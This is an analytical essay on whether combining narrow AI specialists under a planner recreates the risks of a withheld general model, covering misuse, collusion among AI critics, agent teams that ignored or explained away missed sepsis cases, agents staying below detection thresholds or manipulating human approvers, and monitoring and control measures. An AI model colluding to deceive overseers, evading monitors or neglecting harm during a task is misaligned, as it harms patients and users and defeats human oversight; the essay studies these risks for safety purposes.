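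In one example, a programmer wants to count certain stretches of a list. The Conductor assigns one model to develop an efficient algorithm and a second to implement it in Python. The Conductor divides the job, but a much larger general model does the hard part, which is finding the algorithm. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, a commercial product based on both projects, also uses a language model as its coordinator. Sakana trained that model to decide when to delegate, how the agents should communicate and how to combine their work.

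### Changing only the planner

Researchers can test how much the planner matters by swapping it while keeping the tools fixed. Su and colleagues did this with seven planners, six of which they only prompted, and let all seven call the same models and tools.

| Planner | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.7% | 52.4% | 55.8% | 19.7 |
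| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 25.8% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 |

GPT-5, the strongest model, was a worse planner than Qwen3-8B, a tiny model that scores only 4.7% on the exam when it has search and a code interpreter but no other models to call. The difference seems to come from which models each planner used. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 six times per task on average, while GPT-5 gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A weak planner can do very well by handing everything to a strong model, provided one is available.

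Su and colleagues also tested the planners with a different set of models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. This roughly matches the safety proposal, with GPT-5 as the withheld model. Orchestrator-8B scored 73.8% on FRAMES, almost the same as GPT-5 working with only search and a code interpreter. It did not make up for the absence of GPT-5 on the other two tests, scoring 22.0% to GPT-5's 35.1% on the exam and 48.8% to 77.7% on customer service. On both, it scored only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in its pool, did with basic tools. Orchestrator-8B had not trained with these models, so further training might narrow the gap.

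Xu and colleagues tried the opposite swap, replacing their tiny coordinator with Gemini 2.5 Pro and prompting it to choose the models and roles. The average fell from 70.4 to 53.8 in their detailed results, though their text gives 64.1. Gemini had trouble tracking what each of the seven models was good at. That knowledge is narrow, and a small model can learn it by trial and error, which supports Drexler's view that at least part of coordination is a specialty.

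Writing good instructions takes more ability than choosing workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained two Conductors in the same way, one with three billion parameters and one with seven billion. Both learned to use the same mix of workers, but the larger one did better on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to its better instructions. Both were far smaller than the models they directed, however, so a planner may need much less ability than its workers.

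### A frontier model with narrow tools

In all these systems, general models performed most of the tasks. Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford, is closer to a composite of narrow parts. Drexler describes it as a language model directing 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain language or vision models, but a protein database or a program that aligns gene sequences has only one kind of use.

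The planner is usually a frontier general model. For example, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) ran Biomni with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. If the planner has to be the withheld model, Biomni's wide range of narrow tools doesn't support premise 4. A weaker planner that could use similar tools nearly as well would be better evidence for the premise.

*S1-NexusAgent* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a different scientific agent, on a test designed for Biomni. The agent scored 76.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33.6% with Qwen3-8B, so its scientific tools did not make up for the weaker model. Two models trained for Biomni did much better than Qwen3-8B, scoring 58.8% with eight billion parameters and 66.9% with 32 billion. Those two ran in the Biomni agent rather than in S1-NexusAgent, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training a small planner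 for one field can recover a good part of the gap between the weaker and stronger models.

A planner trained for biomedicine is on the narrow side of the dilemma. It may answer many unfamiliar questions in biology but be of little use to a town council. A customer could get a planner for each field and use a router to choose among them, but this would work only for jobs that fall within one field.

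Swapping the model in these agents also changes more than the planning, because the same model interprets the results and reasons about the biology. A low score may mean that the model chose the wrong tools, or that it chose the right ones but misunderstood their output.

### A person as planner

Every customer already has people who can act as the general planner, and no AI developer can withhold them. Someone at the council could read the complaint, ask the chemistry specialist about metallic tastes, use another specialist to look up the pipes, and then decide what to do. Premise 4 is then true without any general AI model. The composite's breadth comes partly from the person, and the specialists can explain subjects that person doesn't know as the work goes on.

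People are slow, however. If a person spends two minutes assigning and checking each step, a job of 1,000 steps takes about 33 hours. A job with a million steps, like the one MAKER completed, would take roughly 17 years of full-time work. Scripting the repetitive parts can avoid much of this work, but not when each result changes what to do next. A person may also miss a bad answer from a specialist in an unfamiliar field.

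Ngo expects strong pressure to take people out of the planning role. He argues that there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. If he is right, human planners would be temporary, though withholding the model would still have gained some time. While the arrangement lasts, people and specialists together can do things that neither could do alone, but at closer to human speed.

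### Planning for specialists that know only their own job

Most of the experiments probably understate what a planner for narrow specialists would need. If the Conductor gives GPT-5 a vague instruction, GPT-5 can often work out what was meant, and may notice that the subtask is a mistake. A specialist that learned only to read chest scans will read whatever scan it receives, even if the patient needed a blood test. Its planner therefore has to give more exact instructions, supply more context and catch more errors.

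A direct test of premise 4 would use a pool of specialists trained from scratch, with no general model among them. Researchers would pair the pool with a series of increasingly capable planners, set jobs that none of the planners had trained on, and compare each composite with the specialists' teacher. The closest existing evidence meets only part of this design. Su and colleagues withheld the strongest model but kept other general ones in the pool, and Biomni has mostly narrow tools but usually relies on a frontier planner.

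A customer doesn't have to wait for that test, because capable general models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V4, can already be used as planners. Open planners are also improving. In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) had models write plans for household tasks from photographs. A newer open model closed most of the gap between their original open planner and a much stronger closed one. No specialists carried out those plans, so the result applies only to planning.

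Premise 4 is therefore plausible for many jobs, though mainly because other developers have released general models. An open planner would add little to a specialist that can do a whole task by itself, and it should be good enough for jobs that people already know how to divide. It is more likely to fall short in work such as unfamiliar scientific research, where deciding which questions to investigate is much of the difficulty. The specialists might answer every question they are given as well as the withheld model could, but the planner might leave out a question that the withheld model would have included.

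## Which dangers return when specialists are combined

Suppose a customer does assemble a composite about as broad as the withheld general model. Premise 5 of the objection is that the danger returns along with the breadth. That may be true of some dangers and false of others. Four need separate treatment:

- A user gains a hazardous ability, such as help with making a pathogen.
- The system pursues an open-ended goal, meaning one that is never finished, such as making as much money as possible.
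- The parts act together against the people they work for.
- Somebody deliberately builds an unsafe agent out of safe parts.

### Hazardous ability in a user's hands

Combined specialists can be misused if together they have the ability to do harm, because the person misusing them supplies the aim. The harm is the same whether one network has that ability or twenty share it. Drexler describes AI services as neutral in their possible uses. He expects advanced ones to make bad actors more powerful, but also to help people detect and defend against them. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Drexler's report, presents him as more concerned about misuse by people than about catastrophes that the services cause by themselves.

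Combining specialists cannot supply information that none of them has, however they encode their messages. Drexler points out that inference can fill some gaps but not all of them. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. So if making a weapon depends on an obscure measurement that the developer kept out of every specialist's training, the composite lacks it too, unless it can look the measurement up or repeat the experiment.

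The limit gives no protection when each part of a harmful task is harmless alone. A burglar could ask one specialist to read a building's floor plan, another to explain how a type of lock works, and a third to work out from a staff rota when the guards change shift, which are all ordinary jobs for those specialists.

Splitting the work can also remove a safeguard, because a general model trained to refuse harmful requests may see the whole request, while a specialist sees only its own step. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues showing that attackers can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of them completes reliably alone. It also cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

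Premise 5 is therefore strongest for misuse. The main exception is hazardous knowledge that is missing from the whole catalogue. This exception depends on what the developer left out, not on how many specialists the remaining knowledge is divided among.

### Whether a system of services has goals

The worry about losing control of an AI system is about the goals it pursues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals. They would try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gather resources. Even a small goal can lead to such subgoals. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine meant to play the best possible chess could pursue that goal by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

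Drexler replies that these subgoals help only an agent whose goal concerns the future. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so gathering resources would waste effort. He thinks nearly all practical tasks are similarly limited in scope and time, including choosing, monitoring and upgrading other services.

He also denies that a collection of agents must amount to one big agent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result in decision theory, shows that if an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, some function U describes them, so that for any two options

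$$A \text{ is preferred to } B \iff \mathbb{E}[U(A)] > \mathbb{E}[U(B)]$$

An agent that meets these conditions is called a utility maximiser, but the conditions are easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once. Each service can therefore be perfectly rational without having any goals about the wider world.

A system made of rational parts may not meet the conditions. Suppose three components vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A function describing the group's choices would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Drexler adds that services can be rivals, with one proposing plans and another criticising them, and that a user can consult either. Treating the services as a single agent assumes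 that the user has no such choice.

This argument refutes the claim that a composite must be a utility maximiser, but it doesn't show that the composite is safe. A company can poison a river even if its directors' votes produce cyclic preferences. Drexler doesn't claim that composites are safe. He concedes that people could combine services into agents of any kind, including a unified AGI, and that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems. He sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and asks for research on how coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour.

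Something like Bostrom's subgoals appears in Drexler's own model. Self-driving cars avoid wrecking themselves, software avoids being discarded by being useful, and AI systems acquire resources by providing services that people pay for. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and compares them to the behaviour of an economy. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer a will behind them. That seems right, although people have often found it hard to change the direction of an economy even when nobody was controlling it.

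In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo argues that once companies have removed people from strategy and execution to save time, they will consolidate their narrow AIs into one system that makes decisions and takes actions. They may well give it an explicit goal with no natural end, such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Goals could also come from the planner. If its training has made it goal-oriented, it can use the other modules for its own ends, and modules that combine well for a customer's purposes would probably combine well for the planner's.

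The two of them disagree more about how likely people are to build a dangerous system than about what would make it dangerous. Breadth makes a system better at pursuing an open-ended goal but does not give it one. A composite that investigates a town's water and then stops may be as broad as one told to raise a share price indefinitely, but it is less worrying. The same is true of the withheld general model, so a composite has no automatic advantage over it on goals. In Drexler's account, a composite does offer more places to intervene, because people can inspect what passes between its parts.

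### Aims that no member holds

Even if every specialist and the planner had harmless aims, the group might not. Suppose a company's software asks three AI reviewers whether a new product is profitable, legal and safe. The company launches products only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

| Reviewer | Profitable? | Legal? | Safe? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
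| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software takes a majority vote on each question and then applies the policy to the results, the company launches a product that every reviewer would have stopped. A vote on the final verdict would have prevented the launch. The decision to launch therefore comes from a rule in the scaffolding, and an auditor who questioned each reviewer separately would find none in favour.

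An aim lasts and shapes later decisions, so one odd decision is not yet an aim. A composite could acquire something like an aim if it stored the launch as a commitment and its planner then judged new proposals by whether they served that commitment. Corporations similarly keep to a strategy after the staff who voted for it leave. The philosopher Christian List (2021) treats corporations, courts and states as goal-directed agents distinct from their members.

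Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Drawing on List's earlier book with Philip Pettit, they suggest that a group of agents may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members, and may carry out strategies that no member could. They also describe a looser arrangement, a market in which agents follow their own incentives and prices combine their decisions, giving the group abilities that no participant has. In either case, it may be hard to say who is responsible for a harm, a difficulty they call the "problem of many hands".

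They present this as a possibility, and experiments so far offer only limited support. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of ten agents on a number-guessing task and found some behaviour that belonged to the group as a whole, though how much varied with the model and the conditions. Some agents got stuck because they did not allow for the others changing their guesses too. These results fall well short of showing a group with a lasting aim of its own.

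### Whether the parts would collude

Drexler discusses collusion because he wants to use advanced AIs to check one another. Some would propose answers and others would look for flaws, so the combination could be trustworthy even if no single system was. The familiar objection is that the systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile, and lists five pairs of conditions that make it easier or harder. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to specialists distilled from one teacher.

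| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Specialists from one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Usually many |
| Success even if some refuse | Failure if anyone refuses | Depends on whether the designer includes critics |
| Similar histories and objectives | Diverse histories and objectives | Different jobs, but a shared origin |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Depends on the memory they share |
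| Common knowledge of all this | Little common knowledge | Probably little, if they know only their own fields |

A designer can arrange most of the conditions in the middle column, and Drexler thinks good engineering favours them anyway. Competing proposals lead to better answers, critics catch mistakes, and a system that keeps no memory between jobs is easier to reuse.

The specialists' shared origin is harder to remove. Suppose a deception fails if even one of ten critics reports it, and each critic independently has a 50% chance of going along. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that their shared teacher passed on a trait that makes every critic go along. The chance of silence then rises to about 5%, and adding critics cannot bring it below that. Subliminal learning gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

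There is better evidence that models share mistakes than that they share motives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or underlying design. Two Llama models, one built on the other, did so in 97% of such cases. Using different developers may not solve the problem, since more accurate models also had more errors in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors partly shared by models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a small exploratory sample of science questions.

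Distillation can add to the overlap. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), students' extra agreement with their teacher on wrong answers was about 0.2% in the basic setting, but about 12% in one where the teacher made more mistakes.

Students of one teacher still differ from it, and can differ from one another. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that distillation often improves a student's scores without making it reason like its teacher. For a simple linear model, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that disagreement among separately trained students grows in proportion to the variance of the noise in the teacher's answers. The same noise makes every student less accurate, so it would be a poor source of diversity.

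Collusion also requires coordination, and general models are fairly good at it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make matching choices without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, though they failed consistently where the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or culture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports weaker performance in games where both players want to match but prefer different options.

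Agents may also coordinate through a shared memory without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), one model stored its half of the needed information in 48 of 50 trials, and in every trial it read a value that another agent had written. The agents were pursuing their own tasks, and the study does not establish that they intended to coordinate. But harm may not require intent. Tomašev and colleagues cite economics research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together just by watching the market.

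A specialist that reads chest scans and keeps no memory could not collude, because fixed functions, as Drexler puts it, cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. General planners and critics would be the components most capable of colluding, particularly if they share a memory and a base model. Some designers will want that arrangement because, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, agents copied from one model tend to work together smoothly.

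Premise 5 is weaker here than for misuse. Specialists that colluded perfectly would resemble the single model they replaced, but breadth alone does not make them collude. The more realistic danger is that a critic distilled from the same teacher as the component it checks will miss the same flaws.

### Why a team can be less careful than its members

A composite can also do harm when none of its parts has a harmful goal. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. They repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models, using the same model for every member of a team.

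In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

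Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

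The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. The manager divided the program into eight modules, and each programmer concentrated on one. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it was missing patients. When an agent did notice, it more often ignored the problem, explained it away or said that someone else should fix it.

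Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests but does not prove that these behaviours account for the gap, because the researchers only observed them and did not assign them. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

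Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the basic team. A document of safety requirements from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

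Each of these agents was a general model in a narrow role, not a narrow specialist. Each could understand what sepsis is and why missing it matters, but none took charge of the whole system. A specialist trained only to write database code might not recognise the harm even if it saw the results. It also couldn't easily serve as safety lead, which requires understanding how all the parts affect the patient. A composite of real specialists would probably need a more general component for that role, which brings back the planner dilemma.

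The experiment therefore suggests that a composite may be *more* dangerous than the general model in some respects, because good behaviour in a single model does not automatically carry over to a team. Premise 5 leaves out this problem. The evidence comes from one family of models and from tasks that force a choice between safety and cost.

### Building an agent on purpose

Drexler's 2019 report includes building unaligned AGI agents among the services that a comprehensive collection of AI services could provide. He hoped, in part, that powerful services would come first, so that people could use them to prepare defences before anyone built such an agent. *Book Review* describes hypothetical AI services that detect a rogue agent, plan a response and design weapons to fight it.

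In an online exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah why someone wouldn't make an AGI by "cobbling together a bunch of AI services" as soon as the services existed. If that were easy, dangerous agents would arrive almost as soon as the services did, leaving no time to prepare. Some people would also have a strong reason to try it, because they might be able to take over the world before the defences were ready.

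Shah replied that connecting bounded services would not produce something that optimises over the long term. He imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor that carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and together they are generally intelligent, but he thought the pair would not develop subgoals such as self-preservation.

Dai asked what would happen if someone told the plan maker to cure cancer. Limiting its thinking to an hour would not stop it from producing a plan that deceived anyone likely to interfere, or even caused human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone rushing to build an AGI might remove that check and send plans straight to the executor.

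Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals could still exist, but "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he could not fully explain why. His clearest reason was that people can inspect a written plan, or check it against a model of what humans approve of, whereas the plans of a single opaque agent may be hidden. He agreed with Dai that the ease of assembly was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

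Dai has the stronger argument on whether assembly is possible. Shah's point about inspection still matters because a careful builder of a composite can do it, but inspection offers no protection against a builder who doesn't want to do it.

Drexler later moved closer to Dai's view. In 2023, he wrote that his report had described a world he anticipated, where dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He thought language models had made general agents more directly accessible than he once expected. In his view, the models have no goals of their own, but depending on the prompt, they can readily play the part of a system that does, including one that proposes plans for world conquest. He still saw little value in building powerful unified agents, but he thought people probably would.

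Besides the specialists, someone assembling such an agent needs a general planner, software that runs the planner in a loop, and an open-ended instruction. Anyone can write the instruction, the software is ordinary, and capable open models can already serve as planners. A developer that withholds its general model keeps its best planner out of the agent, but every strong specialist it releases makes the agent more capable in that specialist's field.

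## Testing and limiting the whole system

A developer who tests each specialist separately before release, and holds back any that can do something dangerous, would miss abilities that exist only when specialists work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of how such abilities arise.

### Skills that appear only in combination

In Spera's model, each skill is a point, and each rule has a set of input skills S and a set of output skills T. A rule fires only when a system has every skill in S, and it then adds every skill in T. Starting from a set of skills A, one applies the rules in rounds until nothing new appears:

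$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup_{(S,T)\,:\,S \subseteq C_i} T$$

The final set is the closure of A, written cl(A), and contains everything the system can reach. If F is the set of forbidden skills, A is safe when cl(A) and F share no members.

The smallest case has three skills, a, b and f, of which only f is forbidden. The only rule is that a and b together yield f. A specialist with skill a can reach nothing else, so cl({a}) = {a}, and likewise cl({b}) = {b}. Each specialist passes on its own, but the pair fails because cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, which includes f.

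Spera's longer example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two skills, reading the traveller's request and looking up their profile. Alone, the first unlocks only a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check, and the second unlocks nothing. With both, the agent can work out the best price, which lets it make bookings. After five rounds it has twelve skills, including selling a discounted package. An auditor who tested the two starting skills separately would conclude that neither could lead to a booking.

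This could not happen if every rule needed only one input. Any forbidden skill would then trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting skill, and the specialist with that skill would have failed its own test. So it matters how common joint rules are. Spera looked for them in 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found at least one in 42.6% of the runs. These were ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure suggests that joint rules are common in such work, but not that dangerous ones are. A program inferred the dependencies in one benchmark, and Spera had not yet repeated the count on two further collections.

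Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of systems that behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions to gain a forbidden one. Jones and colleagues found that attackers can combine individually safe models, an early empirical sign of the same problem in AI.

Removing skills from a catalogue never adds anything to its closure, so if the closure of the whole catalogue contains nothing forbidden, every composite that customers can build from the catalogue is also safe. A developer could therefore calculate one closure, which a computer can do quickly, instead of testing every combination. A catalogue of 1,000 specialists has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to test one by one. The guarantee holds only if customers add nothing of their own, but most will have at least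 web search, an open model and some human expertise.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to know the rules beforehand. Nobody can use the calculation to discover that a and b yield f unless that rule is already on the list. Spera leaves open how reliably software could learn the rules from records of past runs, and such records would not cover untried combinations. The model also treats a skill as either present or absent and assumes that every rule works every time. Real specialists have different degrees of skill, and long chains of steps often fail.

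Spera's further claim that better component design cannot fix the problem seems too strong, because a developer who knows the rule can keep b out of every specialist. But testing specialists one at a time gives no guarantee about the composite, so someone also has to test the composite. Testers could take the whole catalogue, add a strong planner and ordinary tools, and try to make the result do something forbidden. Success would show that the composite can do it, but if they failed, a better planner might still succeed later.

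### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Testers can examine a composite only if they know it exists. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork AGI could emerge in a network of agents without anyone setting out to build one.

The argument for this hypothesis is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough at one thing. Shared protocols let agents from different companies find and call one another, and the network becomes denser as connecting them gets cheaper. Its abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not even need a central orchestrator if agents can buy or borrow skills from each other.

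One of their supporting points, that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, is out of date. As single models become stronger, general ability becomes less likely to appear in a network first. But the economic argument still gives companies a reason to build such networks.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged or is emerging:

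- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become harder quickly, especially while those groups are also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Records of which agents call which show a stable, busy cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".

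The sign about solving tasks is close to a definition of patchwork AGI, and they do not specify how many fields are enough. Their financial analysis example already shows this sign in one field. The cluster is probably the easiest sign to look for, because a platform can search its logs without setting any tests. But a company's payroll agents might also form a stable, busy cluster, and agents that copy or replace themselves would make the logs hard to read.

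A capable group might also keep its activity just below any threshold it knew about. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the criteria and hiding them from the agents. They think general ability may emerge at no clear moment, in which case an overseer would learn more from trends than from any single threshold.

### Better coordination without better agents

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a jump could come from the connections between agents. In its model, a large population of simple agents meet in pairs. A pair does best on average when one agent goes ahead and the other gives way, as when two programmers need to change the same file.

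Each agent has a record that reflects its past behaviour. When two agents meet, they compare records, with some noise, and use the comparison to decide who goes ahead. The decision then feeds back into the records, so a small difference between agents can grow into a lasting division of labour. For one type of encounter, this happens when the following product is greater than 1:

$$\Lambda = \frac{2\beta}{\gamma}\cdot \eta \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\sigma}\cdot u$$

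Here β is how strongly actions affect the records, and γ is how quickly the records fade. The term η is the agents' skill at using the signals, σ is the noise in the signals, and u is the strength of the convention that connects records to roles. The term ρ depends on how the platform matches agents. It is 0 when pairs are random and approaches −1 when the platform pairs agents whose records are opposite.

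Suppose Λ is 0.6 with random matching, so no lasting roles form. If the platform then starts pairing agents with opposite records, the factor 1 − ρ rises from 1 to nearly 2, and Λ rises to nearly 1.2. Stable roles now appear, although no agent has changed and a test of any single agent would give the same result as before. Halving the noise would have had the same effect.

If Λ started at 0.4, even the best matching would raise it only to 0.8, and roles would not form until the agents improved or the platform changed something else. Tests of single agents therefore still help to show how far a population is from the threshold, but an operator also has to measure the connections between agents.

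The result is about whether agents settle into roles, not whether they can do tasks such as writing a financial analysis. Puelma Touzel connects stable roles to general ability through the patchwork hypothesis, but does not test the threshold on deployed agents. Experiments with real models, such as one in which Su and colleagues changed only the planner, do show that coordination can matter a great deal.

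In the model, an operator could forecast the change, because the agents' records begin to spread out in a characteristic way before roles form. But only someone with the platform's access can see those records. The settings that make the forecast clearer also make coordination less efficient. The operator would bear that loss of efficiency, while other people might suffer most of the harm from a missed warning.

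### Where to put a limit

A developer or a platform could limit a composite in four places.

| Place | Example of a limit | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| The planner | It accepts only listed kinds of job and stops after a set number of steps | Help with unfamiliar or very long jobs |
| The catalogue | It leaves out a specialist that would complete a dangerous combination | Every legitimate use of that specialist |
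| The making of new specialists | Someone reviews each order, with a cap on how many a customer can have | Speed when a new kind of task comes up |
| The links between specialists | Some messages have to pass through a monitored gateway | Time, and any information the gateway blocks |

Restricting the planner to listed jobs prevents a composite from handling unlisted problems, where it is most valuable. The council with metallic tap water would get no help if nobody had listed its problem. A limit on steps or running time reduces usefulness less, because most jobs end anyway, and it directly restrains a system with an open-ended goal. A customer who has the specialists' weights can bypass either restriction by replacing the planner with an open model that has no such limit.

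A developer could use the closure to decide what to leave out of the catalogue. Suppose the dangerous combinations are a with b, a with c, and a with d. Leaving out a prevents all three, while keeping a would mean leaving out b, c and d. If a is an obscure skill in virology, few customers will need it, though those few may be vaccine researchers. If a is the ability to read floor plans, too many people need it, and the developer would have to put the limit somewhere else. Leaving out a skill still prevents the dangerous combinations after customers download the weights, provided they cannot easily retrain a specialist to supply it.

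Reviewing orders for new specialists hardly affects common tasks, whose specialists already exist. It mainly delays people with new problems, like the farmer with a new crop disease. Because general ability depends on acquiring new skills, this review is also the limit most likely to keep a composite from becoming general. The reviewer can consider what the customer already has, since an order for b may be dangerous only if the customer has a. But two customers could still pool their specialists. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version of this review for agents that create other agents, in which a platform quarantines any that do so too quickly.

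They also propose limiting the links between agents. For example, an agent that runs code would have to call an agent with access to data through a slow, monitored gateway rather than directly. If a job sent 200 messages through the gateway and each check took 30 seconds, the job would take 100 minutes longer. A user could get around the gateway by pasting one specialist's answer into another, although that would be slow too.

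The safest limit on links would be to cut a composite off from the outside world entirely, but it would then be of little use. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a conflict between safety and usefulness, because something could go wrong through any channel that lets agents do something valuable. They prefer a sandbox with a few monitored openings, where people approve important actions. They warn that a highly capable system might manipulate those people or send them more requests than they could check.

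Limits on the planner and the links therefore suit specialists that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can enforce them. Once customers have the weights, the developer can still control which specialists it adds to the catalogue and which new ones it agrees to make, but fine-tuning weakens even those controls.

### Layers of protection

Because no single measure is likely to be enough, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards. The first is the design of the market where agents trade services. Every agent would have a verified owner, agents doing high-stakes work would put down a deposit that they lose if they cause harm, and trading would pause automatically if activity rose dangerously fast. The second sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to switch it off. The third is monitoring by software and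 independent human overseers, along with testers who attack groups of agents as well as single ones. The fourth is outside regulation, including insurance and rules on who is liable when many agents contribute to a harm.

Like Drexler, they think that visible exchanges between the parts might make a composite easier to oversee than one powerful model. That is plausible if the agents write messages people can understand and the platform keeps full logs. Much of the plan does not exist yet. It would also need some central enforcement, which powerful people or a patchwork AGI itself might take over. Someone running a private composite at home would avoid the market rules and the monitoring, so the law might be the only safeguard left.

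### Whether the law counts models or systems

Laws on advanced AI can apply to a single model or to a whole system, and a composite of small specialists may meet one definition but not the other.

Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system must be based on such a model and be able to serve a variety of purposes. A composite made entirely of narrow specialists would therefore not be a general-purpose AI system, however many tasks it could do. Using an open general model as the planner would probably make it one. Either way, the composite would still be an AI system, so the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring could apply.

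New York's law is about models. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialist distilled from scratch to read chest scans would meet none of these conditions.

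An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but an amendment removed the distillation clause, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the earlier version in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

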